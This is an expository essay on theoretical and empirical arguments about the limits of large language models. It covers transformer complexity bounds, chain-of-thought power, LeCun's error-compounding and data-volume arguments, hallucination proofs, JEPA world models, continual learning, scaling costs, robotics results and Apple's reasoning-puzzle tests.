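Transformers process all positions at once, which makes it practical to train them on trillions of tokens but also makes them shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that their proof reflects a wider "parallelism tradeoff", in which any equally parallel design will have similar limits. If so, a new design could avoid these limits only by giving up some parallelism, which would make it slower to train. They also mention that shallowness could be an advantage because it might steer training away from needlessly complicated solutions, but they have no evidence for this.

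### What chain of thought adds

Chain of thought avoids the bound because the model runs another forward pass for each token of reasoning. To compute parity, the model can write after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Reading 1101 from the left, it writes "odd, even, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. Each word depends only on the word before it and one new bit. The same method works for the shell game, with the model writing the current arrangement of the objects instead of "odd" or "even".

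How much this helps depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out the effect of different amounts. The table combines its results with those that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

| Tokens of reasoning for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Parity |
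| About log n | Still only problems in TC0, with the usual form of attention | No known problem that this helps with |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and some harder problems | The shell game |
| About n² | Everything that takes an ordinary algorithm about n steps, and some harder problems | Routes through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Contradictions among if-then rules |
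| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve | Running an arbitrary program |

The property in the last row is called Turing completeness. A Turing machine is a simple model of a general-purpose computer, with a fixed table of rules, an endless tape of symbols, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time as it moves left or right. A transformer can imitate one by using its growing text as the tape. For each step, it writes a token that records the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

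Turing completeness means that for every program there are weights that would make a transformer carry it out. A critic therefore cannot name an algorithm that no LLM could ever follow. But the theorem does not show that training would produce those weights, or that the computation would finish in a reasonable time. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. The theorem also assumes the transformer can write unlimited text, while real models have a maximum text length, for which Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example.

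Turing completeness is also easy to achieve. John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, is Turing complete but not intelligent. Hassabis's comparison of AI models to Turing machines therefore doesn't show how intelligent those models can become.

### Short training examples and long problems

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether transformers that learn a chain of thought from short examples can continue correctly on long ones, as children who practise addition on short numbers can then add much longer ones. They proved that an idealised learner with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions is guaranteed to do this only for problems in the complexity class TC0. Chain of thought lets transformers express solutions to harder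 problems, but this learner cannot be relied on to extend those solutions from short examples to long ones.

The idealised learner chooses the simplest network that fits its training data. The abilities that generalise to longer inputs are mainly counting and looking at nearby tokens. Copying an arbitrary string and looking up a token by its position do not generalise. The running tally for parity needs lookup by position, since the model has to find the fortieth bit to write the fortieth word. Kraus and colleagues give a version that only needs counting. The model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, the model writes four words and ends on "odd". Parity has this shortcut because it is in TC0, and the shell game presumably has none.

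The barrier disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give each position its own "signpost" token, used in both the input and the reasoning, and have the model record changes in a value instead of the value itself. They prove that the idealised learner can then learn to simulate any Turing machine and remain correct at greater lengths, using a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. In their experiments, small transformers trained with ordinary chains of thought failed on longer parity, logic and permutation problems. Adding signposts and recording changes improved the results. Using the same ideas in prompts also helped three older open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

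This means that how a model lays out its reasoning matters more than the older theorems suggested. The result is weaker evidence for a practical ceiling, because real models have large vocabularies, which could provide signposts for fairly long problems, and developers can train them on long chains of thought as well as short ones.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved a stricter limit for a fixed transformer whose input can grow without limit. If the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, its position markers eventually repeat and small attention weights become zero, so it cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of arbitrary length, even with chain of thought. This does not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, who let the precision grow with the input and assume an idealised attention that ignores everything except the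 best matches.

Unlimited precision does not entirely solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token in an input of n tokens, other than the last token, changes the network's output by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C is a constant for the network. This goes to zero as n grows. Parity requires the opposite, because flipping any single bit reverses the answer. On long enough inputs, the network therefore cannot keep any fixed margin of confidence between the right answer and the wrong one.

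For a network with 50 layers, however, the expression rises until n reaches e⁴⁹, or about 2 × 10²¹ tokens, and then falls. The theorem is correct, but it puts no practical restriction on a deep network reading a book or a large program.

Qiao and colleagues then prove that an agent with a memory and some simple tools does not have this limit. The agent uses transformers with rounded numbers to make decisions and carry them out. For any Turing machine, some agent of this kind computes the same thing on inputs of any length. A Turing machine is itself a small set of rules attached to a large memory, so the transformers only have to supply the rules. This theorem too shows only that suitable weights exist.

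### How well the theories predict real networks

A theorem about an idealised transformer is useful for forecasting only if actual transformers behave as it suggests. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked this in October in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, working out what seven theories predict about 19 tasks and testing those predictions. The tasks included parity, majority (are at least half of the bits 1?), looking up an item in a list, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding routes through graphs. Where nobody had worked out what a theory predicted for a task, the researchers proved it themselves.

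| Theory | How it pictures a transformer | Correct predictions for small trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks out one earlier position | 15 of 19 |
| AC0 | Each head picks out one position anywhere in the input | 12 of 19 |
| TC0 | Heads average over positions, and depth is fixed | 10 of 19 |
| C-RASP | Heads can only count earlier positions that meet a condition | 16 of 19 |
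| MPC | Positions exchange messages and do unlimited work in between | 10 of 19 |
| BAPO | Only a little information passes from earlier text to later text | 12 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if small changes to the input often change the answer | 6 of 9 |

The results in the table come from four-layer transformers trained from scratch on each task, with inputs of size 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 training examples. Each run was repeated with five random starting points. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90% at the largest size, on a scale where 0% is what a model could get by always giving the same answer. A second set of experiments used three sizes of network and nine ways of encoding position. These networks were trained on inputs of up to size 32 and tested on inputs up to eight times longer.

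Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. By a count of the entries in the results table, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions held for the small networks, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones did. This is partly because the tasks were difficult, so a theory that called all 19 tasks hard would have been right about 11 of them. It is also because an "easy" prediction usually means that somebody has designed suitable weights by hand, or merely that no known theorem rules them out, and training may not find such weights.

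Theoretical models can wrongly predict that a task is hard for transformers. One example is majority, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has more 1s than 0s. The star-free, AC0 and BAPO models all imply that transformers cannot compute majority, because attention in these models cannot combine information from the whole input. Real attention takes weighted averages, which is almost exactly what majority requires. The trained networks learned the task, and some trained on inputs of at most 32 bits also succeeded on inputs of 256 bits.

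On parity, the networks failed even on strings of eight bits. Only 256 such strings exist, so a network given 65,536 examples had seen each of them many times. Yet its accuracy on its own training examples was between 50% and 59% in all five runs, little better than chance. A transformer of this size could certainly store the answers for all 256 strings, so the failure must have come from training.

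The sensitivity theory, which Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed in 2024, offers an explanation for why transformers struggle to learn parity. A function's sensitivity is the number of bits in a typical input that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity this is all n bits, while for majority it averages only about √n, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin showed that if a network computes a very sensitive function, slightly changing its weights ruins the answer. Good solutions are therefore isolated points among the possible weights, and gradient descent, which moves by small improvements, is unlikely to find them. Theories based on star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP also predict that parity is hard, but on the grounds of what a transformer can represent, which seems to be the wrong reason.

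Training was also the obstacle on other tasks. The networks could not learn to detect whether a particular link appeared in a list when they got feedback only on the final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and gave feedback on every link, most of the failures disappeared. On binary addition, results improved with more data but varied widely between runs.

Addition is also a warning about how people report this research. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey of theoretical limits, state that transformers of fixed depth cannot add numbers with several digits unless they write out intermediate steps. But binary addition is in AC0, and so also in TC0, which means that the bounds on depth do not rule it out. The survey also presents low scores on hard mathematics tests as a sign of how difficult such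 reasoning is for the best models, including 29.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the top tier of FrontierMath. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Altabaa and colleagues also gave most of the tasks to five LLMs, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. At the largest size, 128, the models could reliably do only the simplest tasks, such as checking whether every bit is 1 or whether a link is in a list. They failed at majority and at looking up an item by its position, both of which a four-layer network can learn. So when an LLM fails at a simple task in a single step, the cause may be its training rather than its architecture.

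With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128, but not bracket matching, binary addition or one of the lookup tasks. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the unusual answer format caused the failures on brackets. On addition, some answers ran out of tokens. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the experiment did not include the stronger models available by the end of 2026. Even so, reasoning had about the effect one would expect from the theorems on chain of thought.

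### Whether errors accumulate

LeCun's best-known mathematical argument against LLMs is about how they generate text. An LLM is autoregressive, meaning that it produces each token from the ones before it. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and that no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

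(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of making an answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. Better training can lower the error rate, but unless the rate reaches zero, the chance of a correct answer still falls toward zero as the answer gets longer. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". He was still making this argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

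The algebra in the exponential error-compounding argument is correct, but the argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that errors are permanent (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

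The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. If 100 tokens in a 10,000-token answer each have a 0.001 chance of error and the others have none, the answer is correct about 90% of the time.

The most important assumption, though, is that errors are permanent. Suppose the system detects and repairs 99% of its errors. The rate of permanent errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 per token, and the chance that an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct rises from 0.005% to about 90%. This only delays the decline, since the chance for an answer of a million tokens is still 0.005%. But if the system gets another chance to repair an error at every later step, the chance of being on course settles at r / (r + e), however long the text becomes, where e is the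 probability of going off course at each step and r is the probability of getting back on. For e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is about 99%.

LLMs do correct themselves. A reply in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that a model reasoning step by step can detect and replace a wrong answer it has written, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Outside checks also help. A model can run a program it has written, or submit each step of a formal proof to a proof checker and go back when the checker rejects one. Another participant says LeCun's argument would apply equally to evolution and science, both of which have ways of removing errors.

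A better version of the argument is that an LLM first learns from text people wrote, but generates an answer by continuing its own text, mistakes included. As the answer gets longer, it may resemble the training data less, which gives us less reason to trust what comes next. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors in generated text grew faster than they would if earlier errors had no effect on later ones. In the forum discussion, GPT-4 played sensible, legal chess for about 30 moves before losing track of the board and proposing three illegal moves in a row.

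How serious this is should depend on whether the training data includes examples of people recovering from similar mistakes. One participant observes that the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so models rarely lapse into ungrammatical text. Scientists, however, seldom publish their false starts. Reinforcement learning now supplies some of the missing examples, because the model trains on its own text and can learn to recover from its mistakes.

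LeCun's formula therefore doesn't describe current models, because it assumes a system that never rechecks its earlier output. Whether an LLM can complete a very long task depends on how often it makes errors and how reliably it notices them, both of which can be measured. Miranda proposes measuring them by fitting the two models of error, permanent and recoverable, to the success rates of systems whose work a program can check.

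### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli offered a proof that no LLM can avoid hallucinating. They define the truth as a function that gives the right output for every input, and count any other output from a model as a hallucination.

The proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. Xu and colleagues list all possible models and all possible questions, then define a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. By making the right answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that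 point in the list, they ensure that every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it has little to do with transformers because it applies to every computer program that gives answers, including programs that nobody would describe as hallucinating. It also doesn't establish which questions a model gets wrong or how often. The world in the proof is constructed solely to contradict the models, and a model that was perfect on every question anyone will ever ask could still fail in that world.

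In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues argued more practically that a model can avoid hallucinating by saying it does not know. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues' definition would count that reply as a hallucination because it is not the right answer, though most people would call it honest.

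Kalai and colleagues think that the first stage of training leads to errors. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, and a model can only learn them if they appear often enough in its training data. They estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. The errors persist because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses instead of answering "I don't know" gets the best score.

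The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer, and to deduct points for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3), so it does better to abstain. A model that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 points on average by answering.

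Models differed widely in this respect in autumn 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, when a model does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A few weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

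All of these are large language models, so next-token prediction alone cannot explain a rate of 59%. The differences probably depend more on how each company trains its models to handle doubt. A low rate does not mean that a model knows more, since one that declined to answer every question would score 0%.

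## Comparisons with how humans and animals learn

Many sceptics point out that people and animals learn from far less data than LLMs need, and conclude that current systems lack something essential, but they disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks it is a model of the physical world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks it is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks it is the ability to generalise.

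### How much a child sees

LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which Yang (2026), in *Yann LeCun: AI trained on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence*, reports from a recent interview. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At about 3 bytes per token, that makes

20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

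16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes. In a September 2026 lecture, which the Chinese technology site Leiphone published as *Yann LeCun's 10,000-word lecture* (2026), he said one person would need about 400,000 years to read the text. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour spent looking at a blank ceiling delivers 7.2 gigabytes, as much as about 16,000 novels. Most of what the eye sends at any moment repeats what it sent the moment before, while writers tend to leave out what readers already know. A defender of LeCun could correctly answer that repetition is useful, because a learner can find patterns only in partly predictable data. But the argument then depends on whether text leaves out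 particular things that a child learns by looking, rather than on the number of terabytes.

People blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet they can develop normal intelligence. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, held Isaac Newton's former professorship at Cambridge and lectured on optics. Hearing cannot make up the missing bytes, because each auditory nerve has only about 30,000 fibres, compared with about a million in each optic nerve. But blind children still touch things and move around, so their example leaves open whether human-level intelligence needs some kind of bodily experience.

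LeCun's conclusion also applies only to text, and developers now train transformers on other kinds of data too. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data, and its performance improves with more training computation. A transformer trained on such data might therefore achieve general intelligence even if training on text alone is not enough.

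LeCun rejects this approach too, because models like Atlas generate images. He gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in, which the current frame doesn't reveal. In his view, a model that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on details that nobody could predict.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants machines to learn world models, so that they can predict what their actions will do. In 2022 he proposed a design for this, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built an unusually simple version with LeCun. It learns from recordings that pair video frames with the actions taken between them, and works as follows:

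1. A network called the encoder turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, *z*ₜ, called an embedding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes *z*ₜ and the action *a*ₜ and estimates the embedding of the next frame, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁.
3. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the actual embedding, ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖². The encoder can leave out details that do not help with prediction, such as the flicker of leaves.
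4. A second penalty keeps the embeddings varied. Without it the encoder could give every frame the same 192 numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. The penalty pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped spread, which the training program checks along 1,024 random directions.
5. To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal and runs many random sequences of actions through the predictor. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, searches again among similar ones, carries out the first few actions of the best plan, and then plans again from a new frame.

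Both networks in this version are transformers trained by gradient descent, so LeCun's programme changes the data and what is predicted more than the type of network. The system also has to replan every few steps because its errors build up when it predicts from its own predictions, the same problem he criticizes in LLMs.

LeWorldModel trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a competing model with a large ready-made encoder. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object in a video jumped to a random place, but not significantly when the object changed colour, so it had learned something about how objects move. It did worse than two competing models at the simplest task, moving between two rooms, and Maes and colleagues say it can plan only a short way ahead.

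*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) improved on this in October by training the same network to propose promising actions as well. Across ten simulated tasks, the success rate rose from LeWorldModel's 50.9% to 93.5%. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. The network learns to propose actions by reproducing recorded ones, so some of the gain probably comes from imitation, which LeCun criticises for needing too much data.

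A larger JEPA, V-JEPA 2, has controlled real robots. Its developers trained it first on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The paper *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports trials on robot arms in two laboratories, with no training on the tasks themselves. The arms reached a target position every time, but grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, the arms picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and the box in 65%. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). The faster planning is a real advantage, but a million hours of video is more than 60 times what the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison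 has seen.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has yet to show what the approach can do at scale. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and still had no product in June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", as ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports. The published JEPA results are for small, mostly simulated tasks, and none shows anything close to the range of an LLM's abilities. JEPA is currently weak evidence for LeCun's view of what LLMs lack, though he could be right even if JEPA turns out not to supply it.

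### Learning from consequences

In a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Richard Sutton argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, but that copying people's words does not give it the world model behind them. In his view, a learner with a world model predicts what will happen and corrects itself when it is wrong, whereas an LLM in use keeps the same weights even when a user's reply is unexpected. He adds that next-token prediction is not a real goal, and that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so there is nothing to learn from.

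Sutton takes animals as his model. A squirrel learns by trying things and seeing what happens, without anyone showing it examples of correct behaviour. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only "a small veneer".

Patel objected that models trained to solve olympiad problems seem to have a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned from experience. Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error.

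Patel asked why developers could not start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle prevents this, but he objected on historical grounds. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computation keep outperforming AI methods built on human knowledge. He suspects that researchers become attached to the human knowledge they started with, though he calls this speculation. His objection is a reason to favor other approaches, but it doesn't establish a limit on LLMs.

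Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's argument, because a model scored on whether its program runs is learning from consequences, although in a narrow setting. His argument still applies once the company releases the model, because this learning then ends.

### Generalising from few examples

Two months later, Sutskever told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He thought this could explain why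 a model that excels in tests might fix a bug by introducing a second one, and then fix the second by bringing back the first.

Humans are far more sample-efficient than LLMs at learning language, meaning they need far less data. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. LeCun puts an LLM's training data at about 20 trillion words, at least 200,000 times as many.

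One reply is that much of a child's learning already happened through evolution. But the human genome has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes of data, so it cannot hold anything like the contents of the internet, though it could encode a very good way of learning. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain our talent for seeing and moving. He says teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he infers that people have a better general method of learning than current AI.

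The inference is plausible but uncertain, because mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities, such as planning, language and a sense of space. The driving example also compares different stages of learning. A teenager has about 17 years of experience before the first lesson, and an LLM that has finished its main training can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra wrote symbolic models of unfamiliar games while it played them. Current systems learn very inefficiently during their main training, but this does not show how efficiently they learn afterwards.

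Sutskever takes human learning as proof that machines can generalise as people do, although he allows that this may be harder if neurons compute more than researchers think. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them publicly. If a new training method supplied that principle, researchers might not need to replace transformers.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills during use, after the main training has ended. People do it all the time. A new employee, for example, learns what each client wants, which colleague to ask, and which official procedures people don't follow. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. They think the world is too big for any developer to teach a machine all this in advance, a view they call the "big world hypothesis"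 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

The most direct way for a model to keep learning is to adjust its weights during use, but training a network on new material often damages what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm his group published in 2024 that resets a small share of rarely used units during training. However, the group's experiments showed that the algorithm keeps a network able to learn new things, which is different from preserving old knowledge.

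Developers currently use substitutes that don't change the model's weights while it works. The simplest is a long context, which keeps earlier conversations and documents in the text that the model reads. But a worker who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 5 million in a working year, far more than a context of 256,000 tokens can hold. The harness, which is the software around the model, can therefore condense the history or save notes, as OpenAI's did when GPT-5.6 improved at unfamiliar games. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but less well for skills that nobody can put into words, such as judging by feel how firmly to grip something. Developers can also retrain the model, but it then learns the lessons late, and what one customer has taught it may be private or useless to others.

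People disagree about whether these substitutes are enough. A commenter on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that continual learning can be a property of the whole system, even if the LLM inside it never changes. That is right in principle, for the same reason that limits on a forward pass need not apply to an agent. Sutton disagrees and thinks that what an agent learns should go into its weights. If notes are enough, an agent should keep improving after months in the same job. Otherwise, it should level off while a human colleague continues to get better.

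Researchers are also building systems that continue to adapt after training. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, published by NYU CDS in November 2026, described a method that Wang developed with LeCun and others. The method lets a world model adapt during planning when its predictions turn out wrong, for instance because the lighting has changed or an object weighs less than expected. This is a limited form of continual learning, far short of an assistant that masters a profession over several years.

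### Whether scale can make up the difference

If a system learns thousands of times less efficiently than a person, a company could in theory give it thousands of times more data. Sceptics answer that the data often do not exist. Psychotherapists, for example, seldom record their sessions and rarely publish the recordings. Sutskever notes that the supply of data for the first stage of training is finite, and he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

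Developers can generate artificial data, but Sutton calls this "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He wants the agent to build and correct its own simulator. His objection is to the human labour required, and it weakens as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

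Reinforcement learning teaches a model little for the computation it uses, because the model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem and then receive a single score for all of them. Reinforcement learning for LLMs started as a tiny share of the cost of training, so companies could expand it about a millionfold without spending much more overall. Once it cost about as much as the first stage of training, another millionfold expansion would multiply the total cost. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that this further expansion would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

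The main reply is that costs are falling. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, costs would fall a millionfold in about five and a half years.

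However, Epoch AI tracks the price of matching a score that some model has already reached, while Ord estimates the cost of training models to go further, so a fall in the first does not guarantee a fall in the second. But Ord's calculation assumes fixed training methods and equipment, and both have changed. GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's launch, which was too little time for anyone to have increased reinforcement learning a millionfold. Ord identified a real cost limit for one way of training models, and developers have since made progress by changing how they train them.

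### Robots as a test

If text leaves out something essential about the physical world, robots should show the gap most clearly. Roboticists have long observed that many things animals do easily are hard for machines, while calculation and chess are easy for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In his September lecture, LeCun asked why nobody had built a general household robot when a ten-year-old can clear a table and load the dishwasher almost without instruction. He also asked where the cars were that could drive themselves anywhere.

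In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept, and packing parts on a production line requires much less adaptation than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. At this success rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts a day would still fail on about 40, which someone else would have to handle.

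The other result is more informative about language models. Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If general-purpose training taught models nothing useful about acting in physical space, Astra should have failed almost every time. But a simulator leaves out much of the friction, wear and clutter that make real robots fail, and 39 failures in 100 would be unacceptable in a home. The current gap in robotics is therefore large, but these results do not show that it is a limit in principle.

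### What human learning can prove

Humans can learn a language from 100 million words and a trade from a few years' practice, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Learning this efficiently is therefore physically possible, but that does not prove every intelligent system has to do it. Inefficient learning is also less of a problem for machines because, as Sutton points out, a company can copy what one digital agent has learned into the next, whereas every child has to learn about the world afresh.

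Some definitions of AGI, such as ARC Prize's, are based on learning efficiency, and a system that needs vastly more experience than people do fails to meet them, whatever else it can do. Under definitions based on breadth or economic value, a sceptic has to show that inefficient learning stops the system from doing something people can do. The best candidates are tasks for which nobody could have collected the data beforehand, such as working for an unusual firm, competing with an opponent who keeps changing tactics, or investigating something no one has studied. An agent doing such tasks has to learn quickly from what it encounters, though it may do so through notes and reasoning rather than changes in its weights.

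## Laboratory tests of reasoning and rule learning

Many sceptics think LLMs match new problems to similar ones in their training data instead of working from rules. On this view, an LLM is like someone who has memorised a table of products but never learned long multiplication, and so cannot multiply numbers outside the table. Ordinary tests cannot easily settle this, because nobody can check trillions of tokens for everything that resembles a test question. Some researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control the rules, the difficulty or the training data.

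### Apple's puzzles

The best-known of these experiments appeared in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought, on four puzzles that get harder as the experimenter adds pieces.

| Puzzle | Task | Where models began to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one (2ⁿ − 1 moves) | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
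| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space ((n + 1)² − 1 moves) | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | 4 to 30 blocks for one model, depending on a setting |

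Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs did about as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same sizes as without it.

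In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He noted that Herbert Simon had solved Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and concluded that models such as Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of reaching AGI. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise to cases like those in their training data but tend to break down on others, and he saw the collapse as further evidence of this.

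### How much the replies explain

Marcus himself raised the objection that many people also fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that people fail because they lack memory, which machines have plenty of. That is a reasonable standard for a machine, but it is higher than human-level intelligence. If people fail at puzzles of the same size, the failure cannot show that LLMs fall short of people.

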